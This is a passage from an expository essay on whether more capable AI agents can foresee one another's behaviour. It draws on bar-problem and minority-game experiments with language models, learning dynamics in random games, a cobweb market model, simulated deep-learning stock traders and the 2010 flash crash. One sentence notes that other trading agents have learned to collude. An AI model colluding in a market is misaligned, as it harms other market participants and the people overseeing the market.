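By this standard, even the smaller models did much worse than coins. But agents told to maximise their own scores have no reason to toss these coins. If the other three agents toss fair coins, going wins when at most one of them goes, which happens half the time. Staying away wins only when all three go, which happens one time in eight. A self-interested agent would therefore always go, so tossing a C/N coin is not a Nash equilibrium, although it is a good rule for the operator of a power grid to impose.

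A fairer benchmark is the symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which every agent goes with the same probability *p*. Going wins if fewer than C of the others go, and staying away wins if more than C of them do. If exactly C go, the agent loses either way. The two chances of winning must be equal, or every agent would prefer one action. With three agents and room for one, this means

(1 − *p*)² = *p*²,

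so *p* = 1/2, and two or more of the three agents go half the time. The overload rate is 50%. In an appendix, Mori and Johnson give the same figure for agents that choose *p* to maximise the expected number of winners.

With four agents and room for two, the condition is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³,

which simplifies to *p*³ − 3*p*² + 1 = 0. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.653. The overload rate is then 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴, or about 57%.

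The smaller models' 53.8% is slightly better than this equilibrium, and only the larger models' 72.5% is clearly worse. In equilibrium, each agent wins about 28% of rounds, compared with 31% if they all toss fair coins. Self-interest alone could therefore explain the smaller models' overloads, even if they forecast one another perfectly.

The game also has lopsided equilibria, in which no agent can gain by switching. In one, the same two agents always go and the other two always stay away, so there are no overloads. In another, three always go and one always stays away, so every round is an overload. A high overload rate therefore doesn't prove that any one agent is reasoning badly.

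The difference between larger and smaller models is uncertain for other reasons. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in their personality prompts and in how they added randomness to the agents' choices, and they report no confidence intervals. In the runs with three larger models and room for one, the overload rate was 25% when all three had the cautious prompt and 89% when all three had the optimistic one. A slightly different mix of personalities could have produced the 19-point gap between larger and smaller models.

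Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. They sorted all 154 agents into three types by behaviour. Of the 20 larger-model agents from the four-agent runs, 19 belonged to a type that took part in an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. But with four agents and room for two, every overload involves at least three agents. If 72.5% of rounds are overloads, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

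The models are also old. Both OpenAI versions date from early 2024, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

### When there is room for half the agents

A month later, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reported a better-controlled experiment with much weaker models. It used seven agents running models such as GPT-2, which are small enough to run inside a car or a medical device without an internet connection. Each model received the recent attendance figures as a string of numbers and gave probabilities for the next one. A separate program added these up to get *f*, the forecast probability that there would be room. The agent then went with probability

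*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*),

where *d* is its "disposition". An agent with *d* = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with *d* = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | How the agents work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each goes with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that change through learning |
| 3 | Different models, with fixed dispositions |
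| 4 | Different models, with learning |
| 5 | Different models, with learning and the ability to form groups with similar agents |

He calculated the results for levels 1 and 2. For the others, he ran 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at each capacity from one to six. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads. When there was room for more than half, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads once C/N passed 0.6. The crossover was again near 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents.

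Level 5 agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over. When one group went, the other tended to stay away, so attendance was typically three or four. This attendance is within a capacity of four but exceeds a capacity of two.

The comparison between simple and sophisticated agents also reflects a difference in information. The level 1 agents are given C/N, while the others know neither C nor N and rely on their models' forecasts. At levels 2, 4 and 5, the agents also learn from their scores. Level 1 therefore succeeds under scarcity partly because it is told the right number. When there is plenty of room, the comparison favours level 5 instead. Its attendance stays around three or four even as capacity rises, so it avoids overloads partly by leaving places empty, while level 1 fills the resource on average.

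When there was room for only one agent, the system at level 5 overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. Johnson describes this as individual success amid collective failure, but an agent also wins by staying away from an overload. These agents could have got the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds, so at least about 90% of their wins came from staying away.

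Self-interest can't explain an overload rate that high. With seven agents and room for one, agents flipping coins set to C/N would overload the system in about 26% of rounds, and agents playing the symmetric equilibrium would do so in about 37%. The level 5 agents overloaded it far more often than either. However, their models only continue a string of numbers, and they learn by making small adjustments to a single disposition. The experiment shows that adding learning to simple forecasters can make crowding worse, as it did in the minority game with short memories. It provides little evidence about agents that can reason about why the others act as they do.

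### One better model, or eleven

The most useful experiment for deciding between relative improvement and persistent shortfall would upgrade first one agent and then all of them. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, did this on a small scale. Eleven agents played the minority game, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They could see the last three winning sides and their own recent choices and scores. Winners scored +1 and losers −1, with these averages per round:

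| Agents using the stronger model | Score of stronger model | Score of weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | none present |

All the averages are negative because the losers always outnumber the winners. Eleven agents choosing by coin toss would average about −0.25, and a perfect split of five to six would give −0.09. The weaker models on their own therefore did about as well as random choice, while groups in which every agent had the stronger model did considerably worse.

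Chong and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of the crowd. Suppose each weaker agent leans towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + *e*, and each stronger agent detects the lean and chooses the opposite side with probability *q*. The two pulls balance when the stronger agents' share of the population is

2*e* / (2*e* + 2*q* − 1).

Below that share, the stronger agents are usually in the minority and win. Above it, they make up the majority themselves and lose if they all keep following the same rule, though they would keep a small advantage if they could spread themselves across both sides. From the agents' choices, Chong and colleagues estimated that *e* was 0.039 and *q* was 0.737, which puts the balance at 14%, or between one and two agents out of eleven. The advantage disappeared at about that point. When there were six stronger agents, they trailed the weaker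 ones by 0.33 a round, slightly more than the 0.30 that the model predicts for agents that don't spread out.

The reversal with six agents doesn't require any skill at predicting what the others will do, since six agents out of eleven that choose the same side are always the majority. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choices. This made the stronger agents less alike in two of the three settings compared, but it didn't restore their advantage.

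The group-wide upgrade hurt performance, so these results are worse for relative improvement than persistent shortfall requires. However, they come from a pilot that tested only one pair of models at low reasoning effort, with one prompt and at most three runs per setting. The single stronger agent's advantage of about 0.11 is smaller than its standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance.

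### Shared reserves and larger groups

In the bar problem, agents overcrowd the bar partly because they can't tell what the others will do. In a social dilemma, they may overuse a resource even if they know this, because each agent gains by taking more while the whole group shares the harm. Some experiments with language models mix the two problems.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The reserve refilled fastest when half full. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going, and could store energy, contribute some, cut its demand or draw on the reserve. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected inflow but could not communicate. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs per model in each condition.

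The agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve. When the reserve could replenish itself by up to 13.75 kWh, all three models preserved it. When it could replenish at most 9.17 kWh, all three drew it down, and on average it fell below half its capacity within five to seven rounds, leaving the agents with less energy later.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a central planner could have sustained the reserve by cutting demand, contributing more or drawing less. Four self-interested agents could also have sustained it if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they would run it down. The language models behaved much like the agents at 90%, so they may have run down the reserve because they gave little weight to the future, as well as because of any difficulty in predicting one another.

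Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the largest groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Asking hundreds of models for a decision every round would be expensive, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs, with instructions to be either selfish or collective. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction had earned more. The programs played three games: paying into a common fund, contributing to prevent a disaster, and harvesting a resource that regrows. The table shows the groups' total welfare on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

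| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Regrowing resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the groups of 64. Some groups of four happened to contain only cooperative agents and did well enough for others to copy them, which helped in the first and third games.

In separate tests without copying, however, Willis and colleagues found that groups made up of Claude's or GPT's collective strategies managed the regrowing resource well at every size up to 256. Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half the possible welfare in groups of 64. The instructions and the choice of model therefore mattered a great deal, even though each program had access only to the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round.

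Language models have also shown some ability to coordinate. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) reports on 20 agents that could talk to one another and move around a simulated space. The agents formed social groups and kept attendance only slightly above capacity, though it continued to fluctuate.

The most favourable result for a capable model comes from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), in which agents running Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. Suppose there are two agents and the whole capacity is worth 2 to each. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and makes a profit of 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each bids 0.1 instead, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9.

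The agents moved to the Nash equilibrium when Yao and colleagues told them to consider only the current round. When the researchers gave two agents a prompt that covered several rounds and explained that everyone gains from lower bids, the agents gradually cut their bids and approached the best joint outcome. In one round, an agent kept its bid at 0.1 after its rival had bid 0.2, reasoning that the rival would probably match the lower bid after seeing it.

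The prompt gave the agents a good deal of help, including advice to match low bids and punish high ones, and there was no comparison with weaker models. Larger groups reached a similar outcome when every agent could see each of the others' bids, but not when they could see only the total, which is all that Arthur's bar-goers learn about one another.

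## Learning while everyone else is learning

An agent that can't simulate its peers can still learn from experience by repeating what has worked and dropping what hasn't. This is a sound policy for slot machines whose odds never change. It is less reliable when the peers are also learning, because they adjust to the agent while it adjusts to them, and its experience reflects how they used to behave.

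Suppose the matcher in matching pennies is trying to estimate how often its opponent plays heads, and the true rate is 70%. It needs about 320 rounds to estimate that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But the opponent starts losing as soon as the matcher favours heads, so it may change its habits long before round 320. If the matcher uses only the last 100 rounds, the margin of error grows to about nine points. Using more rounds makes the estimate more precise but also more likely to be out of date. If both agents become equally faster, the matcher gets through 320 rounds sooner, but its opponent also changes its habits sooner.

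### Two learners in a random game

Game theorists have known since the 1960s that learners' strategies can cycle in particular games. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such games are typical. They generated random two-player games in which each player had 50 possible moves. A table of random numbers gave each player's payoff for every pair of moves and stayed fixed while the players learned. The parameter Γ (gamma) set how far the players' interests conflicted. At Γ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss, and at Γ = 0, their payoffs are unrelated.

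The players learned by a rule that economists use to describe how people learn in laboratory games. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it at each step:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power β × score.

The number α is the rate of memory loss. At α = 0 the player weighs its whole history equally, and at α = 1 it considers only the latest step. At α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one. The number β measures how strongly the player responds to the scores. At β = 0 it ignores them and picks at random. At β = 0.01, it is 2.7 times as likely to pick a move as one that scores 100 points lower.

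The rule uses the opponent's exact probabilities, so the learning involves no chance. Even so, the players often failed to settle. In some games their strategies reached a fixed point. In others they cycled forever or changed chaotically without ever repeating. In the most irregular case, a move could be likely for a short burst and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long period. The payoffs also alternated between calm periods and bursts of fluctuation, much as prices do in financial markets.

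Learning tended to settle when the players had directly opposed interests and short memories, and to be chaotic when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with estimates from experiments on people and concluded that real decision-making may well be close to the chaotic region or inside it. However, the comparison is loose because most of those experiments used games with few moves.

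### Adding more players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players, *p*. They calculated when learning settles on a single fixed point in games with a very large number of moves. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, the condition is

α/β > √(*e*(*p* − 1)).

| Players | α/β must exceed |
|---|---|
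| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 101 | 16.5 |

With 101 players instead of 2, the players must therefore forget ten times as fast, or respond to their scores a tenth as strongly, for learning to settle on a single fixed point. For any fixed α and β, learning stops doing this once there are enough players, so the region of stable learning shrinks to nothing as players join. When payoffs conflict (Γ below 0), chaos replaces most of that region. When the players' interests are aligned, learning usually still settles, but on any of several fixed points, depending on where the players began.

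Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, call the ratio α/β "irrationality", because a high value means a player forgets quickly or pays little attention to what works. An upgrade that gave every player a longer memory and a sharper response would lower the ratio and push the group towards instability, which is a problem for relative improvement.

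The result is limited to one family of learning rules. A game with 10 players and 10 moves each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate only small games, with at most five players, who had four moves each. For larger games they relied on the calculation. Their games are also unusual in that each payoff depends on the exact combination of everyone's moves, so one player's change of move can turn any other player's best move into a bad one, however many players there are.

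In many real settings, each peer matters less as the crowd grows. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) studies a game of this kind. Every player chooses one of two actions and plays it against each of the others in a separate two-player game. The payoffs in these games shrink as players join, so the total at stake stays about the same. If neither action has a built-in advantage, learning settles on a single fixed point when α/β is above (1 + Γ)/2. The number of players does not appear in this condition.

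In simulations with 100 players and Γ = −0.5, the threshold for α/β is 0.25. The players settled down at 0.3, while the same game kept fluctuating at 0.1. But when they settled, every player chose between the two actions with equal odds, because the fast forgetting that made them stable also kept them from learning anything useful. Chan and Galla also found that learning settles more easily when players have a built-in preference for one action, but they still concluded that games with many players are often unlearnable, even with only two actions.

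### How far ahead an agent can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an agent's picture of its peers is off by a small amount ε, and that the error grows to ε*e*^(λ*t*) after time *t*. The growth rate λ is known as the Lyapunov exponent. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Suppose errors grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) each second, so that λ = 1. If an agent's initial error is a thousandth of Δ, its forecast lasts ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 seconds. If its measurements are a thousand times more accurate, the initial error is a millionth of Δ and the forecast lasts 13.8 seconds, only 6.9 seconds longer.

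If every agent becomes ten times faster and otherwise behaves as before, errors grow ten times as fast, so λ rises to 10 and the original forecast lasts 0.69 seconds. Each agent can make as many decisions in that time as it used to make in 6.9 seconds, so measured in decisions, it can see as far ahead as before. To forecast 6.9 seconds ahead again, it would need an initial error of one part in 10³⁰. This is the clearest case of persistent shortfall, but it depends on the joint dynamics being chaotic. If the agents settle down or repeat a cycle, errors don't keep growing and a forecast can last indefinitely.

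The formula also understates the difficulty of forecasting, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly how its peers will react and is unsure only about their current state. It can overstate the difficulty when the agent needs only an average, which can stay predictable after the details no longer are.

An agent that doesn't know its peers' rules could look through its records for a moment that resembled the present and see what happened next. Galla and Farmer point out that this works only if the chaos has few dimensions, meaning that a few numbers can describe the system's state. Suppose the agent wants a past example that matches the present to within a tenth of the range on every dimension. It needs roughly 100 records if there are two dimensions, but roughly 10²⁰ if there are 20, which would take about three million years to collect at a million records a second.

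For this reason Galla and Farmer conjecture, without proving it, that players who learn only from past data can't learn some games, whatever learning method they use.

### Paying for a better forecast

So far the players have had no choice about how they learn. In *A Rational Route to Randomness*, Brock and Hommes (1997) let them decide whether a better forecast is worth its cost, and found that this choice can itself make prices unstable.

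Their example is a market for a crop that takes one period to grow, so farmers must guess the harvest price when they plant. A farmer can assume for free that the last price will hold, or pay for a perfect forecast. After each harvest, farmers tend to switch to whichever method would have earned more after costs.

*Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) gives a version in which supply reacts 2.7 times as strongly to price as demand does. If everyone uses the free method, a price slightly above normal makes farmers plant too much. The next price is then 2.7 times as far below normal, so farmers plant too little, and the swings keep growing. The perfect forecast costs 1 per period. If the price starts 0.10 above normal, the market develops as follows.

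| Period | Price compared with normal | What a perfect forecast would have added to profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | – |
| 2 | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | +0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −1.97 | 4.91 |

In periods 2 and 3 the forecast would have cost more than it was worth. In period 4 it would have been worth almost five times its cost, so the farmers now buy it, and the price returns to normal. Both methods then give the same answer, so the farmers stop buying the forecast, and the next small disturbance starts the swings again.

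If most but not all farmers switch to the better method each time, the swings can continue without any outside disturbance, and Brock and Hommes proved that they can then be chaotic. The cause is again how strongly farmers respond to differences in profit, which β measures. In Hommes's example, the price is stable when β is low, loses its stability when β passes about 0.77, and becomes chaotic at higher values such as 5. No farmer has a reason to pay for a forecast that is no better than a free one, but when most of them stop paying, the price swings again because the paid forecasts were keeping it steady.

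The model also gives some support to relative improvement. If the perfect forecast is free, the price always returns to normal, however strongly the farmers respond. If it isn't free, halving its cost doubles how strongly they can respond before the price stops returning to normal. When farmers always switch to the better method, cutting the cost to a hundredth makes them start buying the forecast after a price change a tenth as large. For AI agents, much of the cost of a forecast is computing time, and an agent that can model its peers with little computing time has less reason to stop doing so in calm periods.

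In *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, Branch (2002) added an intermediate third method, which adjusts gradually to past prices. If this method is free and gives enough weight to older prices, it can also stabilise an otherwise unstable market.

However, the model assumes that farmers can buy a perfect forecast. The forecaster would have to know what every other farmer believes, which Hommes considers virtually impossible in a real market. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether agents could foresee what their peers will do, but it does show that they might not always use such foresight if they had it.

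### AI traders in a simulated stock market

The learning rules above are simple enough to analyse with equations. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) tested a more capable kind of learner. Its traders used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward.

Gufler and colleagues built simulated markets for ten American stocks, including IBM and Coca-Cola. They estimated investors' demand from records of share ownership between 1982 and 2021. Returns were partly predictable because company characteristics, such as profitability, and investors' unexplained enthusiasm for a stock tended to drift back towards their usual levels. In each period, a trader saw the company's characteristics and a price that did not yet reflect the traders' orders. It then divided its money between the stock and a safe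 asset, and its purchases pushed the stock's price up.

The markets had one, two or five AI traders, whose combined wealth was 1%, 5% or 10% of the stock's total value. During training, the traders explored by investing random shares of their wealth. Gufler and colleagues then stopped the learning, measured how the traders performed in new periods, and compared the results with a benchmark of rational traders. These rational traders know exactly how prices form, can work out investors' hidden enthusiasm from the price, and allow for the effect of everyone's orders. No real trader could know this much, so the benchmark is an upper limit on what an AI trader could learn.

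A lone AI trader with 1% of the stock's value earned about 3.7% per period, compared with 4.6% for its rational counterpart. The table shows how far the AI traders fell short in each setting, in percentage points per period.

| AI traders | Combined wealth 1% | Combined wealth 5% | Combined wealth 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The gap was largest for five traders with 10% between them. In that setting, rational traders would have earned about 1.2% per period, while the AI traders lost about 1.8%. But at 10%, the gap first shrank as traders were added, from 2.2 points with one trader to 0.9 with two, then grew to 3.0 with five.

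This may be partly because splitting the same wealth among more traders makes each one smaller. Gufler and colleagues show that a given mistake costs a large trader more, because its orders move the price further. But trader size can't explain everything, since a lone trader with 5% fell short by 1.6 points, while two traders who each had 5% fell short by only 0.9. The results also varied a good deal from stock to stock.

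Gufler and colleagues divided the 3.02-point gap for five traders with 10% into three parts:

| Source of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weaker opponents | −0.88 |
| Failure to learn the best response | 2.91 |
| Noise from the others' exploration | 0.99 |

The first part is negative because AI opponents leave more profit for others to earn than rational ones do. A trader who knew their strategies perfectly would have earned 0.88 points more than in the all-rational market. To measure the second part, Gufler and colleagues trained one AI trader against four others with fixed strategies. It earned 2.91 points less than the best response to those strategies would have. The third part is the further loss when all five traders explored at the same time during training, because each one's random orders disturbed the prices the others were learning from.

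The moving target therefore accounts for only about a quarter of what the traders lost through poor learning. They lost the rest even when the target was fixed, and a better algorithm might recover much of it. This favours relative improvement. But the loss from exploration was larger in bigger groups. With 10% of the stock's value, it was 0.36 points for two traders and 0.99 for five, while with 1% it was close to zero for both group sizes.

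In a separate test, Gufler and colleagues trained an AI trader alongside four rational traders and then had it trade against four AI traders. When the five together had 10% of the stock's value, it earned returns 2.8% higher than a trader trained with exploring AI peers. This measures the effect of noise less directly than the 0.99 points, since the rational traders also followed different strategies. Still, it suggests that an agent learns more from peers that behave consistently, even if it later meets others that don't.

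The AI traders did not destabilise the market overall. With five traders and 10% of the stock's value, returns were about 3% less volatile than without them, although rational traders would have reduced volatility by 4.6%. The AI traders did worse when the supply of shares rose temporarily. Rational traders would recognise a bargain and buy, reducing the price fall by about 15%. The AI traders took the low price as a sign of weak demand, and the price fell slightly further than it would have without them.

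The experiment probably exaggerates the noise from exploration, since few firms would train a program by placing random orders in a live market. But firms do retrain their programs on market data that reflect the behaviour of rival programs, and Gufler and colleagues argue that this has a similar but weaker effect. They recommend testing a trading program first in a simulated market that reacts to its orders while its rivals' behaviour stays fixed, and then among other learning programs.

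Their design also hid past trades from the traders, which ruled out the collusion that other trading agents have learned. They tested only one learning algorithm, first published in 2015. They did not compare a group of weak learners with a group of strong ones, so the experiment can't show whether upgrading every learner would narrow the gap.

### Where learning settles

Learning may reach an equilibrium more often in real interactions than in random games, because many real interactions have more structure. Pangallo and colleagues examined games with two players and two actions each, and listed several kinds in which learning reaches an equilibrium. These include games where players can rule out bad actions one by one, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Learning also settles in potential games, where each time a player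 improves its own payoff, a single measure shared by all players rises too, until no player can improve by changing its action alone.

The commuters in the earlier traffic example are in a potential game. If they switch roads one at a time, and only when it saves them time, they stop at the even split. They swing back and forth only if they all react at once to the same reading. A game can therefore have a stable resting point that learners keep overshooting because they react too quickly.

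Cycles are common in games like matching pennies. If both players respond quickly, each keeps reacting to the other's last change. Pangallo and colleagues found that this can produce both regular cycles and chaos, even when each player has only two actions.

Whether learning settles also depends on how the agents are connected. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that interact only with their neighbours in a network. The agents use Q-learning, a close relative of the rule in the random games. Its exploration rate plays the same role as α/β, so a higher rate makes an agent's choices more random. The paper proves that learning always settles if this rate is high enough, and that the rate needed depends on how many neighbours an agent has.

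In one of the games studied, an exploration rate above 2 guarantees stability when the agents form a ring, because each agent has two neighbours. This holds for 15 agents or 15,000. If 15 agents are all connected to one another, each has 14 neighbours, and the rate must be above 14 for the same guarantee. Simulations confirmed that the rate needed stays level as a ring grows but rises in proportion to the number of agents in a fully connected group. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) extends the analysis to random networks and finds that large groups can learn successfully if the expected number of neighbours is limited.

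This is the best evidence that a large population of learning agents need not be chaotic. A designer could limit each agent to a few contacts, as with warehouse robots that deal only with others nearby. This is harder in a market, where every trader affects the price that all the others see.

The exploration that keeps learning stable also makes agents often pass up the better action. In Hussain and colleagues' example, at the exploration rate that guarantees stability, an action that earns one point more against every neighbour is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the alternative. They reduced the loss by lowering the exploration rates step by step until learning was about to become unstable, but their method needs a central controller to set the rates.

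### Agents that can reason about their rivals

One objection is that a capable agent would stop following a rule that kept it in a cycle, because it would notice the cycle, predict its rival's next move and exploit it. Pangallo and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that players in experiments probably do change how they learn as a game goes on.

They have two replies. The first, which draws on Brock and Hommes, is that working out a rival's next move takes effort, and a mixture of careful and simple forecasters can itself produce complicated behaviour. The second is that cycles and chaos can arise whenever players switch moves quickly, whatever their reason for switching. A player who exploits a cycle changes it, and a rival with the same ability will respond. Foster and Young's theorem, discussed earlier under prediction, also applies to any learning rule, but only in certain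 two-player games.

Neither reply rules out better methods. *Convergence and Connectivity* cites a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no "uncoupled" learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player adjusts its strategy without using the other players' payoffs. The proof does not apply to an agent that knows its rivals' payoffs and uses them, and neither does Galla and Farmer's conjecture, which concerns agents that have only past data to learn from.

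Agents built on language models may also be able to ask a rival about its aims, propose a convention or work out why it made an unexpected move, as one of the Gemini bidders did when it held its bid at 0.1. The results on simple learning rules are therefore a better guide to programs that adjust to past profits, as many trading programs do, than to agents that can talk to one another.

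## What fast trading programs did in the flash crashes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about 13 minutes and had almost recovered 23 minutes later. Regulators and economists have since reconstructed this flash crash almost second by second. Their evidence gives less support than one might expect to the common claim that the crash proves fast trading programs can't foresee what they will jointly do.

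### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies or to protect against a fall in it. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The E-mini trades only on Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A trader can post an order at a stated price and wait, or trade at once against an order that someone else has posted. When sellers have filled all the waiting buy orders at one price, the next sale is at a lower price.

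Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length. Prices had been volatile all day, which Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, blamed largely on bad economic news from Europe. Chilton writes in *Crash Cart* (2010) that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

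At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

This rule has a weakness, because volume counts how often contracts change hands, not how many buyers want to keep them. If a few traders pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth 100 times in a minute, the volume is 100,000, and the program tries to sell 9,000 contracts in the next minute. The same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts through a mix of manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time. That sale took more than five hours, according to the official account quoted in a 2011 draft of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper. This time the program sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

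High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs were among the first to buy. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold index funds or individual shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. After about ten minutes the high-frequency traders had accumulated some 3,000 contracts, and several began to sell, often to one another. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, yet their combined holdings changed by only about 200.

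Meanwhile, the waiting buy orders were running out. By 2:45:28 they covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen from 1,127.75 index points at 2:32 to 1,070 by 2:45:27, and within about a second it dropped to 1,056. The next sale would have taken it down another 6.5 points. Globex has a safeguard that stops trading in the E-mini if the next trade would move the price by more than 6 points, so it halted the market for five seconds. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price hovered for a few seconds and then climbed, reaching 1,123.75 by 3:06.

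Many individual stocks and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Some small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and there were now very few buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most securities were trading at normal prices again.

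### What sixteen accounts did

Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. It identifies the two accounts in each trade and which of them had the waiting order. Among the more than 15,000 accounts that traded, the researchers looked for middlemen, which bought and sold all day while holding little.

Kirilenko and colleagues selected accounts that traded at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended the day with a position averaging no more than 5% of their trading volume, and kept their holdings close to that position from minute to minute. They classed the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest, almost 200, as market makers. The 16 high-frequency traders did 34% of all trading in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

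The classification uses only the earlier days, so it doesn't show how an account behaved in the crash. To find out, Kirilenko and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others. For every second, they related the change in each group's holdings to what the group already held and to the price changes in that second and the previous 20.

Outside the crash, high-frequency traders bought about 31 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible change, than when it stayed the same. They sold when the price fell. Market makers did the opposite, buying about 15 contracts for each tick the price fell. The table compares these figures with those from the 13 minutes of falling prices.

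| Group | Contracts bought per one-tick rise, outside the crash | During the fall |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 31 | 33 |
| Market makers | −15 | −1 |

The market makers had almost stopped buying as prices fell, while the high-frequency traders behaved much as before. Only one of the 24 regression coefficients describing the high-frequency traders' behaviour changed by a statistically significant amount, about what chance alone would produce. The paper's best-known conclusion, that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell, is based on this result.

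The conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, the figure of 33 has a margin of error of roughly 14 contracts either way, and a 40% change in how the high-frequency traders responded to prices could have escaped notice. The regression also explains only about 2% of the second-to-second variation in their holdings, so they might have changed their behaviour in ways it doesn't capture.

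The 2014 draft does report one difference on 6 May. High-frequency traders are usually quick to take the last waiting orders just before a price moves. They made 58% of these purchases before price rises on the three earlier days, but only 39% on 6 May. Most of the lost share went to what Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic traders, who hold larger positions for longer and may include arbitrageurs. The high-frequency traders might have become more cautious, or others might have become more active.

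A trading program can do harm without changing how it trades. A program that sells whenever the price ticks down has little effect in a calm market, because the price soon ticks up again and the program buys. In a market with a large, persistent seller, it keeps adding to the selling. The 2014 draft concludes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

### Did the fast traders fail to anticipate one another?

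During the fourteen seconds of hot-potato trading, programs that bought contracts to resell them apparently failed to predict that so many others would be selling too. If so, the crash would be a good example of persistent shortfall, since the traders were similarly fast and had years of practice against one another.

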